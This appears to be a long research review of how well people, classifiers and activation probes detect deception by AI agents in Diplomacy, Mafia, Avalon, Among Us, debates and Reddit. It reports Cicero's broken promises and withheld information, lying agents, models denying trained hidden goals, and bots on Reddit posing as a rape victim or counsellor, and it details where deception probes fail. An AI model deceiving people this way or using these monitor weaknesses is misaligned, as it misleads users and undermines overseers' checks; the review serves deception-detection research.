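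Judges recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. They did worst with silent video. They were about as accurate with written transcripts as with sound recordings, so judging honesty isn't obviously harder in a text chat.

Lies are much rarer in most conversation than in these experiments. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 messages are lies and that a judge has the same success rates as Bond and DePaulo's. The judge will catch about 24 lies but mistake about 370 truthful messages for lies, so only 6% of the messages labeled as lies will be lies. Overall accuracy will rise to 60%, although the judge is no better at spotting lies.

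### Truth-default theory

The communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people normally assume others are being honest, without considering the alternative, until something triggers suspicion, such as a reason to think the speaker has a motive to lie. Levine regards this default as useful even though it lets some lies through, because most people are honest most of the time and conversation would break down if listeners checked everything.

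The rules of a hidden-role game give some players a motive to lie, so everyone has reason to be suspicious before the first message. But suspicious people can still lean towards believing what they are told, and in Levine's first experiment on the subject, even the participants whom the researchers had made most suspicious did so.

Levine also argues that people make poor lie detectors when they rely on cues such as a speaker's manner. He recommends relying more on what people say and the context in which they say it. Diplomacy is a good game for studying this because it leaves a record of what players promised and what they did.

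### How Cicero tied its messages to its moves

Seven players each control a European power just before the First World War. Every turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their moves at the same time. One player's army can support another's, so players need allies, but no promise is binding.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how Meta's Cicero chose its words.

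1. A planning module predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversations so far, then chose a move for Cicero.
2. It gave the language model an "intent", which consisted of Cicero's planned move and a plausible move by the other player that would benefit Cicero.
3. The language model wrote a message to fit the intent. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, it might ask Italy for support there.
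4. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.

The language model learned from nearly 13 million messages in human games, some of which were lies. If the team had paired each message with the sender's actual move, the model would have learned to write friendly messages while planning attacks. Instead, they used a second model to infer the move each message implied, and trained this second model only on exchanges that an automated lie detector had judged truthful.

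Meta entered Cicero in 40 online games against 82 people, who didn't know they were playing a machine. Its average score was more than double theirs. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that their method made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, added that Cicero might change its mind about a move but didn't intentionally lie.

Park and colleagues dispute this with examples from the game transcripts. In one, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany once England believed it. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal before making the promise. In another game, Cicero attacked Russia after the two had agreed not to fight.

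Cicero's design allowed false promises in three ways. It revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a promise could match the plan when sent and be false a minute later. Its intents for future turns came from a model that imitated human players rather than from the planner, so a promise about a later turn might not have matched any plan Cicero had. In a test, the filter for messages that contradicted the intent caught only 65% of them. Either of the last two could explain the promise to England, but the transcript doesn't show which.

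The filter that protected Cicero's position also made it conceal information, such as which territory it was about to attack. Screenshot's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, as saying "the bot will strategically leave out information".

Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because Park and colleagues require deception to be systematic but not intentional. A handful of chosen examples can't show that Cicero misled people systematically, because they don't show how often it did.

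### Players mark the lies

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, collected more systematic evidence by running 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Players knew in advance a machine was taking part, but not which opponents it controlled. They marked each message they sent as a truth, a lie or neutral, and each one they received as a truth or a lie. The instructions defined lying broadly enough to include hedging about an alliance.

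The table gives the results by sender and recipient. Software detected the broken promises by comparing the moves that players mentioned with the moves they made.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Sender marked as lie | Recipient suspected a lie | Broken promises detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 273 (5.3%) | not applicable | 63 (1.2%) |
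| Cicero to person | 6,960 | not applicable | 1,005 (14.4%) | 53 (0.8%) |

Wongkamjan and colleagues report lower rates for people's lies than the table does, 0.6% to other people and 3.7% to Cicero, because they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. The table divides each count by the messages that people sent to that type of recipient, human or Cicero. On either calculation, people lied more often to Cicero.

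People caught only five of the 45 lies that other people told them. Marking 7.1% of messages at random would have caught about three, so these games provide no clear evidence that people could detect lies. They suspected more than three times as many messages as senders had marked as lies, so they weren't too trusting overall, but most of their suspicions were wrong.

People suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as those from other people, but nobody knows how many of these suspicions were correct, because Cicero couldn't mark its own lies. The software flagged Cicero for broken promises about half as often as it flagged people. That comparison is unreliable, because when experts checked a sample of the flags, only about half were correct. The rates also count every message, so Cicero's rate could be lower because a smaller share of its messages contained promises.

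The software also missed promises to form an alliance, which don't mention a particular move. Several of Park and colleagues' examples involve promises of this kind, so the low rate doesn't refute them.

Cicero may have seemed dishonest because its messages didn't fit the game. Jonathan May, who co-wrote the study, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that what Cicero says is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". A player could easily mistake such a message for a lie. Players may also have distrusted anyone they took for a machine. The team asked players to guess which opponents were machines, so it could test this by checking whether players also suspected people they mistook for Cicero.

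Players' guesses about which opponents were Cicero are weaker evidence than they seem that people can recognize a machine. By the end of a game, their average F-score was 0.81, and Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero. But in a game with three people, four of each person's six opponents were Cicero, so a player who called all six machines would have a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.80.

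Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it also held 59% of the seats, and it didn't necessarily win by misleading anyone. People were persuaded by 21% of other people's suggestions for moves they hadn't already planned, but by only 11% of Cicero's. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, letting some of them talk made little difference to their scores. People might respond to talk differently, but Cicero seems to have won more through tactics than persuasion.

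### When is a broken promise a lie?

In one game, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France, a human player, agreed and marked the message as true, then moved into Burgundy. France may have lied and mislabelled the message, or may have meant it and changed plans later.

This ambiguity affects the whole study. Experts reviewed 1,611 messages that people had sent in four of the games. The senders had marked 75 of these as lies and the experts marked 16, but the two groups agreed on only three. Agreement beyond chance was almost nil (a kappa of about 0.05).

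People did somewhat better when judged against the experts' labels. In a sample of 1,868 messages that people received, the experts identified 12 lies, and the recipients had suspected five of them. Recipients suspected 15% of all the messages in the sample, so they would have suspected about two of the 12 by chance. People may therefore have noticed the broken promises that experts recognise, even though they missed the lies that senders admitted to, but 12 lies are too few to be confident of this.

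Recording each player's plan when they send a message would help distinguish lies from changes of mind. A promise is a lie if it contradicts the sender's plan at that moment, but one that contradicts only the final move may have been sincere. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded people's planned moves only before each round of negotiation, and plans can change as people talk. Cicero's intents could provide this record for the current turn, but its intents for later turns don't represent its plans.

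### RogueAI: choosing between two machines

In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unclear intentions by assigning intentions to the machines. They present their game as a revised Turing test in which the player knows that both witnesses are machines. The player questions the two agents about a fictional crime, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. One agent must always tell the truth, while the other is guilty and may lie when it helps. The player can ask each agent up to four questions, and neither agent sees the other's conversation. The player then shuts down the agent that seems deceptive.

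Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Visitors to an Italian science festival started 467 games over three days and reached a verdict in 415. They chose correctly in 235 of those, or 56.6%.

If everyone had guessed, the expected number of correct verdicts would have been 207.5. The distance from chance in standard errors is

z = (235 − 207.5) ÷ √(415 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.7.

If players had guessed at random, a result at least this far from 50% would occur less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 61%, so the players probably did slightly better than chance. This calculation treats the games as independent, but visitors could play more than once and may have helped each other at the shared computer. If the 415 games provided only as much information as fewer than about 218 independent games, the result would no longer meet the usual standard of statistical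 significance.

The score is very close to what Bond and DePaulo's results would predict. They used a statistic called d′ to measure how well judges separated lies from truths, and it averaged 0.24. Under the standard statistical model, a judge with that average would pick the liar out of a pair about 57% of the time. But the festival visitors could ask their own questions and typically saw about three answers from each agent, so they may have learned less from each answer than the judges in the older studies.

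None of the players' strategies clearly helped. Most players asked both agents similar questions, and about 43% asked about specific facts of the case. Those who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. Players who directly accused an agent of lying did worse than those who didn't (50.6% versus 60.2%), though this gap could be due to chance. Accuracy was lowest, at 46.7%, in a story where the guilty agent impersonated a superhero, but the differences between stories could also be due to chance.

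### Was there a cue that people missed?

The deceptive agent asked the player questions three times as often as the truthful one (0.36 versus 0.12 per answer). It also used about twice as many hedging words, such as "perhaps", and its answers were slightly shorter, averaging 71 words versus 75.

Candussio and colleagues combined these differences with the use of ellipses in a simple statistical rule that identified the deceptive agent in 75.6% of games. They describe the deceptive agent as giving less help, answering more briefly and hedging more, but the rule doesn't measure helpfulness directly. Its strongest predictor was the agent's questions back to the player.

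The researchers built and tested the rule on the same set of games. They divided the games into five parts and tested the rule on each part after fitting it to the other four, which guards against overfitting to individual games. The test doesn't show that the rule would work elsewhere, because every part used the same model, stories and prompts, and the researchers had examined these cues in the full set of games before building the rule.

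The prompts probably created much of the cue. In all three stories, the prompts tell the guilty agent to divert the conversation when the player asks certain incriminating questions, which could easily lead it to ask questions back. They tell the truthful agent to explain anything it leaves out, which makes its answers longer. A liar with different instructions might show none of these signs.

A rule that picks the agent with the shorter answers was right in 60.8% of games. That is only four percentage points better than the players, and using the rule requires knowing that the liar writes less.

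A new player had no way to know that, because the game reveals the agents' roles only after the verdict. The statistical rule, by contrast, was trained on more than 300 labelled games at a time. People who played again could have studied the earlier transcript, but Candussio and colleagues don't report whether they improved. A fair comparison would give people labelled examples before they play, as Cui and colleagues did for their language-model judges.

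*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a review of research on human lies, considers whether people detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong signs or because there are few reliable signs to find. RogueAI's agents did give reliable signs, so a lack of signs can't fully explain the players' low score. This is consistent with Levine's doubts about such signs in people, because human liars vary, while every liar in RogueAI was the same model with much the same instructions.

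RogueAI also doesn't involve a group. The player questions two agents, neither of them human, and nobody else can contradict the liar, defend the innocent suspect or persuade the player to accuse the wrong one. The player knows that exactly one agent is deceptive and has to choose between them, whereas a trusting player in a mixed group could believe both.

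## Which automated methods find the deceiver?

In RogueAI, a simple statistical rule picked out the lying agent more often than people did, but the test used only one model and one set of prompts. In a mixed group, a detector has to judge people as well as machines. Researchers have tried several kinds of detector, which need different information.

| Method | What it reads | Does it work on people? |
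|---|---|---|
| Transcript classifier | The chat, and sometimes the votes | Yes |
| Probabilistic graph | Votes and mission results, with hints from the chat | Yes, in games with recorded moves |
| Model trained on deceptive tactics | The chat and the moves | Yes, with modest results |
| Probe | A model's internal activations | No |

Most of these methods perform role detection, whereas a probe is meant to detect whether a model is being deceptive at a given moment. Detectors of machine-written text, such as GPTZero, do neither.

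### Learning from human games

A program can learn from past games how players in each role tend to talk. *Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia* (Ibraheem, Gates and colleagues, 2020) reported that a classifier told mafia from bystanders with 70.3% accuracy in text games between people, and did better than the players.

That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the players were bystanders. In a later set of games from the same group, 334 of 421 players were bystanders, so a program that called everybody a bystander would be right 79% of the time. If the 2020 games had a similar mix, the classifier was less accurate than that, and it was useful only if it caught some of the mafia. The fact that it beat the players is better evidence, if both had seen the same amount of each game.

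Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022) recruited people online to play the later games. Their paper, *Putting the Con in Context*, compares three classifiers that all use small language models from 2018 and 2019.

- One reads a single player's messages and estimates the probability that the player is mafia.
- Another reads the conversation up to each message, estimates the probability that a mafia member wrote that message, and averages the results for each player.
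- The last uses GPT-2, an early forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, which the team trained to write the next message for a given role. It checks whether a player's real messages were more probable coming from a mafia member or from a bystander.

The team trained the classifiers on 39 games and tested them on five. Excluding players who never spoke left 29 bystanders and 10 mafia. Each classifier labeled as mafia the ten players it rated most suspicious. The scores imply that the two classifiers that used the whole conversation each caught five of the ten mafia, while random picks would catch between two and three on average. Both classifiers were 74% accurate, the same as labeling all 39 players bystanders.

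Random picks would catch five or more about 6% of the time, so the test is too small to support a firm conclusion. Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero say that the classifiers can't reliably identify the mafia, though the text contains some information about roles.

Some of that information is how much people talk. Mafia members averaged 8.9 messages each and bystanders 4.2, and 69 of the 72 players who never spoke were bystanders. Mafia members also accused others more often. The GPT-2 classifier seems to have learned this, because in one test game it rated a bystander who kept accusing people as the most suspicious player. In a sample of five games, only bystanders expressed confusion. By that standard, Jackie's remark about still figuring out its thoughts would have made a mafia agent look innocent, so a detector that relies on signs learned from people may misjudge machines.

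### Are models harder to catch than people?

*Hidden in Plain Text* uses GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, as a detector without special training. The model receives a transcript of the daytime talk and votes that omits the roles of eliminated players, and it picks the two players it rates most likely to be mafia. The study ran it on 35 games among GPT-4o agents and on 28 of the human games that Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero had collected.

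The table shows how often the detector correctly named at least one of the two mafia members, by the number of game days it had read.

| Days read | Model games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% (11 of 35) | 46% (13 of 28) |
| 2 | 51% (18 of 35) | 57% (16 of 28) |
| 3 | 69% (22 of 32) | 74% (17 of 23) |
| 4 | 78% (7 of 9) | 63% (5 of 8) |

The averages are 52% for models and 59% for people, and the study concludes that models deceive better. But the averages count most games three or four times, and the study reports no significance test. On the first day, when each game counts once, a gap of 15 points or more in either direction would arise by chance about 22% of the time. The gap also reverses on the fourth day, though few games lasted that long. Part of the difference arises because the human games had slightly fewer players, so guessing would succeed in 40% of them, compared with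 38% of the model games.

The two kinds of game also differed greatly in length. The agents wrote about 110 words per message and nearly 30,000 per game, while people wrote six per message and about 430 per game.

The detector's accuracy rose as it read more days, which the study takes as evidence that the long transcripts didn't overwhelm it. However, later days also reveal who died at night, and every victim is a bystander. By the fourth day, three deaths have cleared three of the ten players, which alone raises the chance of guessing at least one mafia member from 38% to 52%. Accuracy could therefore have risen even if the detector struggled with the length.

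A detector could do fairly well in the human games by suspecting whoever talked a lot. That clue may have been missing from the model games. If ten copies of GPT-4o all write long messages, the mafia among them will be harder to find even if they lie no better than people do.

The results suggest only that GPT-4-Turbo was somewhat worse at identifying roles in these model games, and even that difference may be due to chance. A better test would run the detector on games in which people and agents share a chat and play both roles.

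### Inferring roles from votes and missions

Rahimirad and colleagues concluded the opposite, that people deceive better than models. Their Avalon agent, GRAIL, gives more weight to what players do than to what they say.

GRAIL infers the players' roles using a factor graph, a network that links unknown quantities to the evidence about them. The evidence is who went on each mission, how everyone voted, and whether the mission failed. One part of the graph enforces the rule that exactly two players are evil. The other parts use a small neural network to estimate how likely a player with a given record is to be evil. Rahimirad and colleagues trained the neural network on records of more than 100,000 online games, without any of the chat.

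A small example from their paper shows why this sort of calculation helps. Two of the five players, Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve, are evil, and an evil player on a mission sabotages it 70% of the time. The ten possible evil pairs are equally likely at first, so each player has a 40% chance of being evil.

Alice and Bob go on the first mission, and it fails. Bayes' rule weights each pair by the probability that it would have caused the failure.

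- If Alice and Bob are both evil, the probability is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.
- If exactly one of them is evil, which is true of six pairs, it is 0.7.
- If neither is evil, it is 0.

Alice belongs to the first pair and to three of the six, so

P(Alice is evil) = (0.91 + 3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.91 + 6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.59.

Bob also rises to 59%, and the other three fall to 27%. Carol and Dave then go on the second mission, and it fails too. Each mission must have included an evil player, which leaves four possible evil pairs, each combining Alice or Bob with Carol or Dave. Those four players are now at 50% each, and Eve must be innocent. The smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that reasons step by step, failed to work out that Eve was innocent.

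GRAIL compares the most likely set of roles in which a player is evil with the most likely set in which the same player is good, instead of adding up all the possibilities. Rahimirad and colleagues chose this method because it is better at handling fixed rules, such as the number of evil players. After the first mission, it would put Carol at 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.91), or 43%, instead of 27%. GRAIL's estimates are useful for ranking suspects but shouldn't be taken as exact probabilities.

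A language model then reads the chat and outputs whether suspicion of each player should go up, go down or stay the same. The method doesn't ask it for a number because language models often handle numbers badly. The software converts the output into a prior probability slightly above or below 0.5, and lets it move further from 0.5 as the game goes on. Suppose that after both failures the model's output is that suspicion of Alice should go up, and the software sets her prior to 0.6. This multiplies her odds of being evil by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, which raises her probability from 50% to 60%. Bob's falls to 40%, since exactly one of the two is evil.

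GRAIL approves a team only if it estimates that every member is more likely to be good than evil. The language model also writes GRAIL's messages, using the graph's probability estimates.

In games against other agents, GRAIL won about 75% of the time even when it ignored the chat and used a small Llama model to write its messages. Votes and missions evidently gave it most of the information it needed. The chat mattered more in games against people.

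### How well did GRAIL do against people?

GRAIL won ten of 15 games against people (67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 85%). Its opponents were novices who didn't know that machines were playing, and the agents' human teammate may have contributed to the wins.

The agents' votes on proposed teams are more direct evidence of detection. GRAIL was better than the human players at approving teams without an evil member and rejecting teams with one (p = 0.007). This result may exaggerate how much better GRAIL is at detection, because it always votes according to its beliefs, whereas people may approve a team they doubt to see what happens.

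Rahimirad and colleagues also note that the agents repeated themselves, which made them easy for people to detect. This may have helped the human teammate, since all the machines were on the good side.

Rahimirad and colleagues base their conclusion that people deceive better than agents on GRAIL's estimates of who was evil. Against agents, these estimates were nearly certain by the end of longer games. Against people, they still distinguished the two sides, but with less confidence. But a novice who votes erratically will also make the estimates less certain, without trying to deceive anyone. The researchers acknowledge that differences between their prompts for good and evil agents also complicate the comparison. Neither their study nor *Hidden in Plain Text* shows whether people or models are the better liars, because the people and models in both studies differed in much more than their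 skill at lying.

GRAIL's method works on human members because it needs no access to a player's mind or software. It needs recorded moves and a large collection of past games. An ordinary discussion has neither, and in basic Mafia there is little to record besides votes.

### Training a model on tactics and beliefs

Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, trained a language model to reason about what a deceiver wants others to believe. They trained it on 250 five-player games of simplified Avalon, in which language models wrote almost all of the dialogue. Each speaker had an assigned tactic from a list of 37, which includes telling half-truths, falsely claiming that everyone agrees, and turning an accusation back on the accuser, as well as honest moves such as sharing evidence.

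One good player in each game is the Investigator. After every round, a language model writes out the Investigator's reasoning in a fixed order.

1. It explains each player's behaviour twice, first assuming that the player is good and then that the player is evil.
2. It gives each player a level of suspicion, from minimal to extreme.
3. It describes what each player believes.
4. For strong suspects, it also describes what they want others to believe.
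5. It writes a message to the group and names the suspected evil players.

In one game, a two-person mission fails and an evil player deflects the blame. The Investigator infers that this player hopes the uncertainty will delay an accusation.

Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, to imitate this reasoning and then rewarded it for correct conclusions, among other things. Their best detector also learned to label each player's tactic. It named exactly the two evil players in 18 of 25 new games. The same model did so in 12 games before this training, and random guessing would succeed in about four. Claude Opus 5.5, a far larger model, also succeeded in 18, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 16.

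The detector was much less successful with people. Saad and colleagues tested it on 20 games that six people had played, and it solved seven, compared with two expected from random guessing. Before training, the model had solved four with the same prompt and eight with a different one, so training didn't reliably improve the final verdict.

Training did raise this detector's F1 score for accusations across all rounds, from 0.43 to 0.58. However, a detector that always accused all five other players would have a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.57. Saad and colleagues report that the improvement came mainly from higher recall. Some of it may therefore come from accusing more players rather than from understanding them better.

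One likely reason for the weak transfer is that the training dialogue was machine-written. Saad and colleagues note that such dialogue may lack the hesitations and changes of subject found in human deception. The human games also had special roles that the training games did not, such as Merlin, who has to hide what he knows.

### How probes work

The methods described so far judge players from the outside, whereas a probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built probes for Phi-4, a Microsoft model from 2024.

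1. They ran Phi-4 on pairs of contrasting examples, such as ready-made questions and answers preceded by an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest.
2. They saved the activations from the middle of the model, at layer 20 of 40. These form a list *h* of 5,120 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word).
3. They fitted a weight for each number, giving a list *w*, and a constant *b*. The probe's estimate that the text is deceptive is

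   p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

4. They kept the weights fixed and applied the probe to new text from Among Us.

Each game had five crewmates and two impostors, all language models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report the results as AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

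A probe trained on material unrelated to the game had an AUROC of 0.984 on players' statements. Across all actions, its AUROC was only 0.653 when it was given only the action. Most of these actions were not speech, and a decision to walk to another room looks much the same whoever makes it. When the probe was also given the agent's private reasoning, its AUROC rose to 0.948.

The high score for speech may partly reflect detection of roles rather than deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had GPT-4o-mini label the deceptive actions, and its labels closely matched the impostor role. They acknowledge that the probe might detect words associated with being an impostor or a crewmate. Distinguishing an impostor's lies from its honest statements would be a harder test.

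The probes did not work on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions with correct and incorrect answers. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a model can process a wrong answer while still trying to be truthful. If so, the probes detect something closer to an intention to deceive than to falsehood, which would help in a game where players often make honest mistakes.

### Do probes work on new kinds of deception?

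A probe that recognises only the kind of lie it was trained on is of little use in a mixed group. *Rift* (2026) tested whether a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, could recognise lies about science or history. The probe did so perfectly on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. But the examples shared a template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template rather than deception.

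Results are worse when the type of deception changes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on several data sets and tested each probe on the other sets. In a model with 4 billion parameters, a probe trained on one set scored 0.854 on another, called MASK. With the same two sets, the probe for a model with 27 billion parameters scored 0.222, well below chance, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Choosing a different layer of the model didn't help.

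*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) suggests that ordinary probes can fail on new data because they combine general signs of deception with quirks of their training data. A probe that used only a small, well-chosen part of the activations did almost as well on new data as one trained directly on that data. Finding the right part in advance is difficult, and the study's method succeeded only partially.

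Broader training seems to help too. *Telling FIBS* trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, including Among Us games, and found that the probes performed better on larger models. To score a response, the researchers ask the model a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", supply the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and compare the probe's scores for the two. This comparison cancels some of the influence of the surrounding conversation.

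In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal. One was telling the truth, but the other had been trained to have that goal. One probe caught 94% of the lies while wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials. No transcript classifier could do this, because the transcripts had an identical structure and gave no sign of which model was lying. An earlier study by Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective in the same setting.

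The FIBS probes are designed to detect only statements that the model believes are false, not misleading truths or vague talk. In Milkowski and Weninger's Among Us games, the coders' labels suggested that falsification was rare, so even a perfect probe of this kind might have caught very little deception.

### False alarms and human members

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs when it is set to raise few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by agents that use software tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but when set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

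With a false-alarm rate of 2% per message, an honest agent that sends ten messages would trigger at least one false alarm in about 18% of games, if the alarms were independent. Voting out agents after a single alarm would therefore eliminate many honest agents.

Probes also need access to a model's activations, which the developers of closed models such as GPT-5 don't normally give to outside researchers. *AgentDecept* instead fed transcripts from Google's Gemini into an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model. The same method could score a person's messages, but the activations would show how GLM-4.7-Flash processes the text rather than what the person believes, so the probe would in effect be another transcript classifier.

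## What happens in discussions where lying is not part of the rules?

Findings from games like Werewolf may not hold in online debates or software projects. Everyone in the game has agreed that some players will lie, but people in a debate or a project haven't and, if truth-default theory is right, they rarely consider that somebody might be deceiving them.

One can also object that the games are not evidence of dishonesty at all, because a model that is given the role of a wolf and told that wolves win by staying hidden is following instructions. Similarly, we learn little about how an actor behaves at home from watching him play a murderer.

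The objection is right that a game can't show how often a model would mislead people without being given a reason to. But a game can show whether a model is able to mislead people and whether they notice. A villager who trusts a wolf holds a false belief even if the rules told the wolf to lie. A fraudster who instructs a bot to deceive customers relies on the same skill.

Detection rates from games may carry over less well than skill to discussions where lying is not part of the rules, because villagers in the game are already looking for liars. A detector trained on role-played lies may also have learned to recognise role-play.

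### Arguing about diets

The first of these studies outside hidden-role games is *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2024). University students and agents debated which of four diets best combines nutrition with concern for the climate, and the only secret was that some of the players were machines. The journal version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 with the same results.

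Each game had six seats, and players talked privately in pairs for up to an hour. A player earned one point for changing somebody's mind and three for ending the game with the most popular opinion. Seventeen games had seats for three students and three agents, ten had only humans, and ten had only agents. The agents ran on GPT-4 and Llama 2, both from 2023. The researchers did not mention machines until the end, and they identified players by colour to avoid implying that everyone was human.

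The students changed their minds after 4 of 134 completed conversations with an agent (3%) and 39 of 295 with each other (13%). After allowing for differences between players and games, Flamino and colleagues estimate that the odds of a change were about six times higher with a human partner. This estimate is uncertain because students changed their minds only four times with agents, and its margin of error runs from about twice to 25 times.

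The agents nevertheless earned more points than the students. Flamino and colleagues suggest that many agents argued well, but agents may also have gained points by switching to the majority opinion, since joining the majority earned as many points as persuading three people. Agents were prompted either to persuade the other player or to make sure they were in the majority, and they changed their own opinion after 32% of their conversations with students.

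In a survey after the mixed games, students named 18 agents and 24 humans as the most convincing player, and 31 agents and 11 humans as the least convincing. A student in a full game chose among three agents and two people, so random choices would have put about 25 agents on each list. Agents were therefore named most convincing less often than expected by chance, and least convincing more often. However, students could find a player's arguments about diets unconvincing without suspecting the player of lying.

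Later debates suggest that the agents did poorly because of this set-up. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), when GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than people in 64.4% of the debates that weren't ties. Without that information, there was no clear difference. *This House Debates AI* (2026) pitted Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates, and the model won 51.2%.

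### How suspicion spread

Flamino and colleagues searched the students' messages for "bot", "AI", "ChatGPT" and "chatbot", and found that 14 students, in 9 of the 17 mixed games, had identified an agent as a machine. The search would have missed anyone who kept their suspicions private. In one of the all-human games, a student wrongly accused another person of being a machine.

Accusations came up in 21 conversations between a student and an agent. In 13 of these, the agent gave itself away. In six cases the agent malfunctioned, for example by arguing against its own message or greeting its partner halfway through the conversation. In the other seven, its writing was too long, formal or repetitive.

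In the remaining eight conversations, the student was already suspicious because they had met an agent earlier or heard about one from another student. Flamino and colleagues call this "hunting". These students often began by asking whether the other player was an AI. The 21 accusations are therefore not independent detections, because one clumsy agent could cause several of them.

Students also warned each other in about six conversations. But 13 of the 27 students in the nine affected games never accused anyone, and an agent that one student had exposed could still pass as human to the next student. The private conversations probably slowed the spread of suspicion, because in a group chat like the one in the Mafia games, everybody would have read the first accusation.

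### Bots on a social network

*LLMs Among Us* (2024) tested whether people could tell which accounts were bots on a private server running Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. Over three rounds of four days each, 36 people and 30 bot accounts discussed world politics. The bots used ten personas, each of which ran on GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2 in turn. Participants knew that there were bots but not how many. When the researchers asked them after each round which accounts were bots, they were right 42% of the time.

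A follow-up study helps to explain how people can do worse than a coin flip. Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, showed 1,095 people the first five replies in two of the Mastodon threads and asked them to mark the ones by bots. These readers were also right 42% of the time. In 49% of their judgements they took a bot's post for a person's, which leaves 9% in which they took a person's post for a bot's. (The paper calls the 49% a false negative rate, but the figure fits its other results only as a share of all judgements.)

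Suppose that 70 of every 100 posts came from bots. The readers' judgements would then look like this.

| | Marked as bot | Taken for human | Share marked as bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 posts by bots | 21 | 49 | 30% |
| 30 posts by people | 9 | 21 | 30% |

In this case the readers could not tell bots from people, though rounding could hide at most a slight ability. Any other mix of posts would mean that they suspected people more often than bots. They scored below 50% because they usually answered "human", while bots had written 85% of the posts in the original discussions.

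However, the researchers had given the people in those discussions personas to play, in the same format as the bots' prompts. People playing a character may sound a lot like bots doing the same, so bots could be easier to spot among people who say what they really think.

Readers also reported feeling less comfortable with posts they believed came from bots. Radivojevic and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about robots that look almost human. Since the readers couldn't tell which posts came from bots, their discomfort probably came more from that belief than from the writing.

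The persona affected detection much more than the choice of model, just as the prompt did in the Turing tests. Two of the personas that people detected least were politically vocal women who were good at organisation and strategy, and whose purpose was to spread misinformation. *AI Among Us*, a University of Notre Dame article about the study, says this suggests that bots designed to be good at spreading misinformation are also good at hiding what they are. But the detection rates don't show whether anybody believed the misinformation.

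People did better in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which compared real Reddit discussions with ones written entirely by language models. Participants failed to pick out the human discussion in 39% of cases. Many said the machine-written ones were too polite and had no slang or swearing.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on people who, unlike the participants in all these studies, had not agreed to take part in research.

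The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". Their accounts replied to 1,061 posts with comments written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For each post, the software generated 16 drafts and a language model picked the best one. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of its results, gives these success rates.

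| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, with the poster's age, politics and other traits inferred from past posts | 18% |
| AI, with only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| People | 3% |

The gap between AI and people is large, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the 3% covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who made little effort. Compared with individual regular users, the best AI condition still ranked above about 99% of them. The team also dropped more than half of the posts because they were later deleted, which could have biased the rates if deletion was related to how the discussion went.

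Many of the comments were deceptive in a way the table doesn't show. According to the forum's moderators, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The experiment didn't compare comments with and without invented identities, so we can't tell how much these lies contributed to the deltas.

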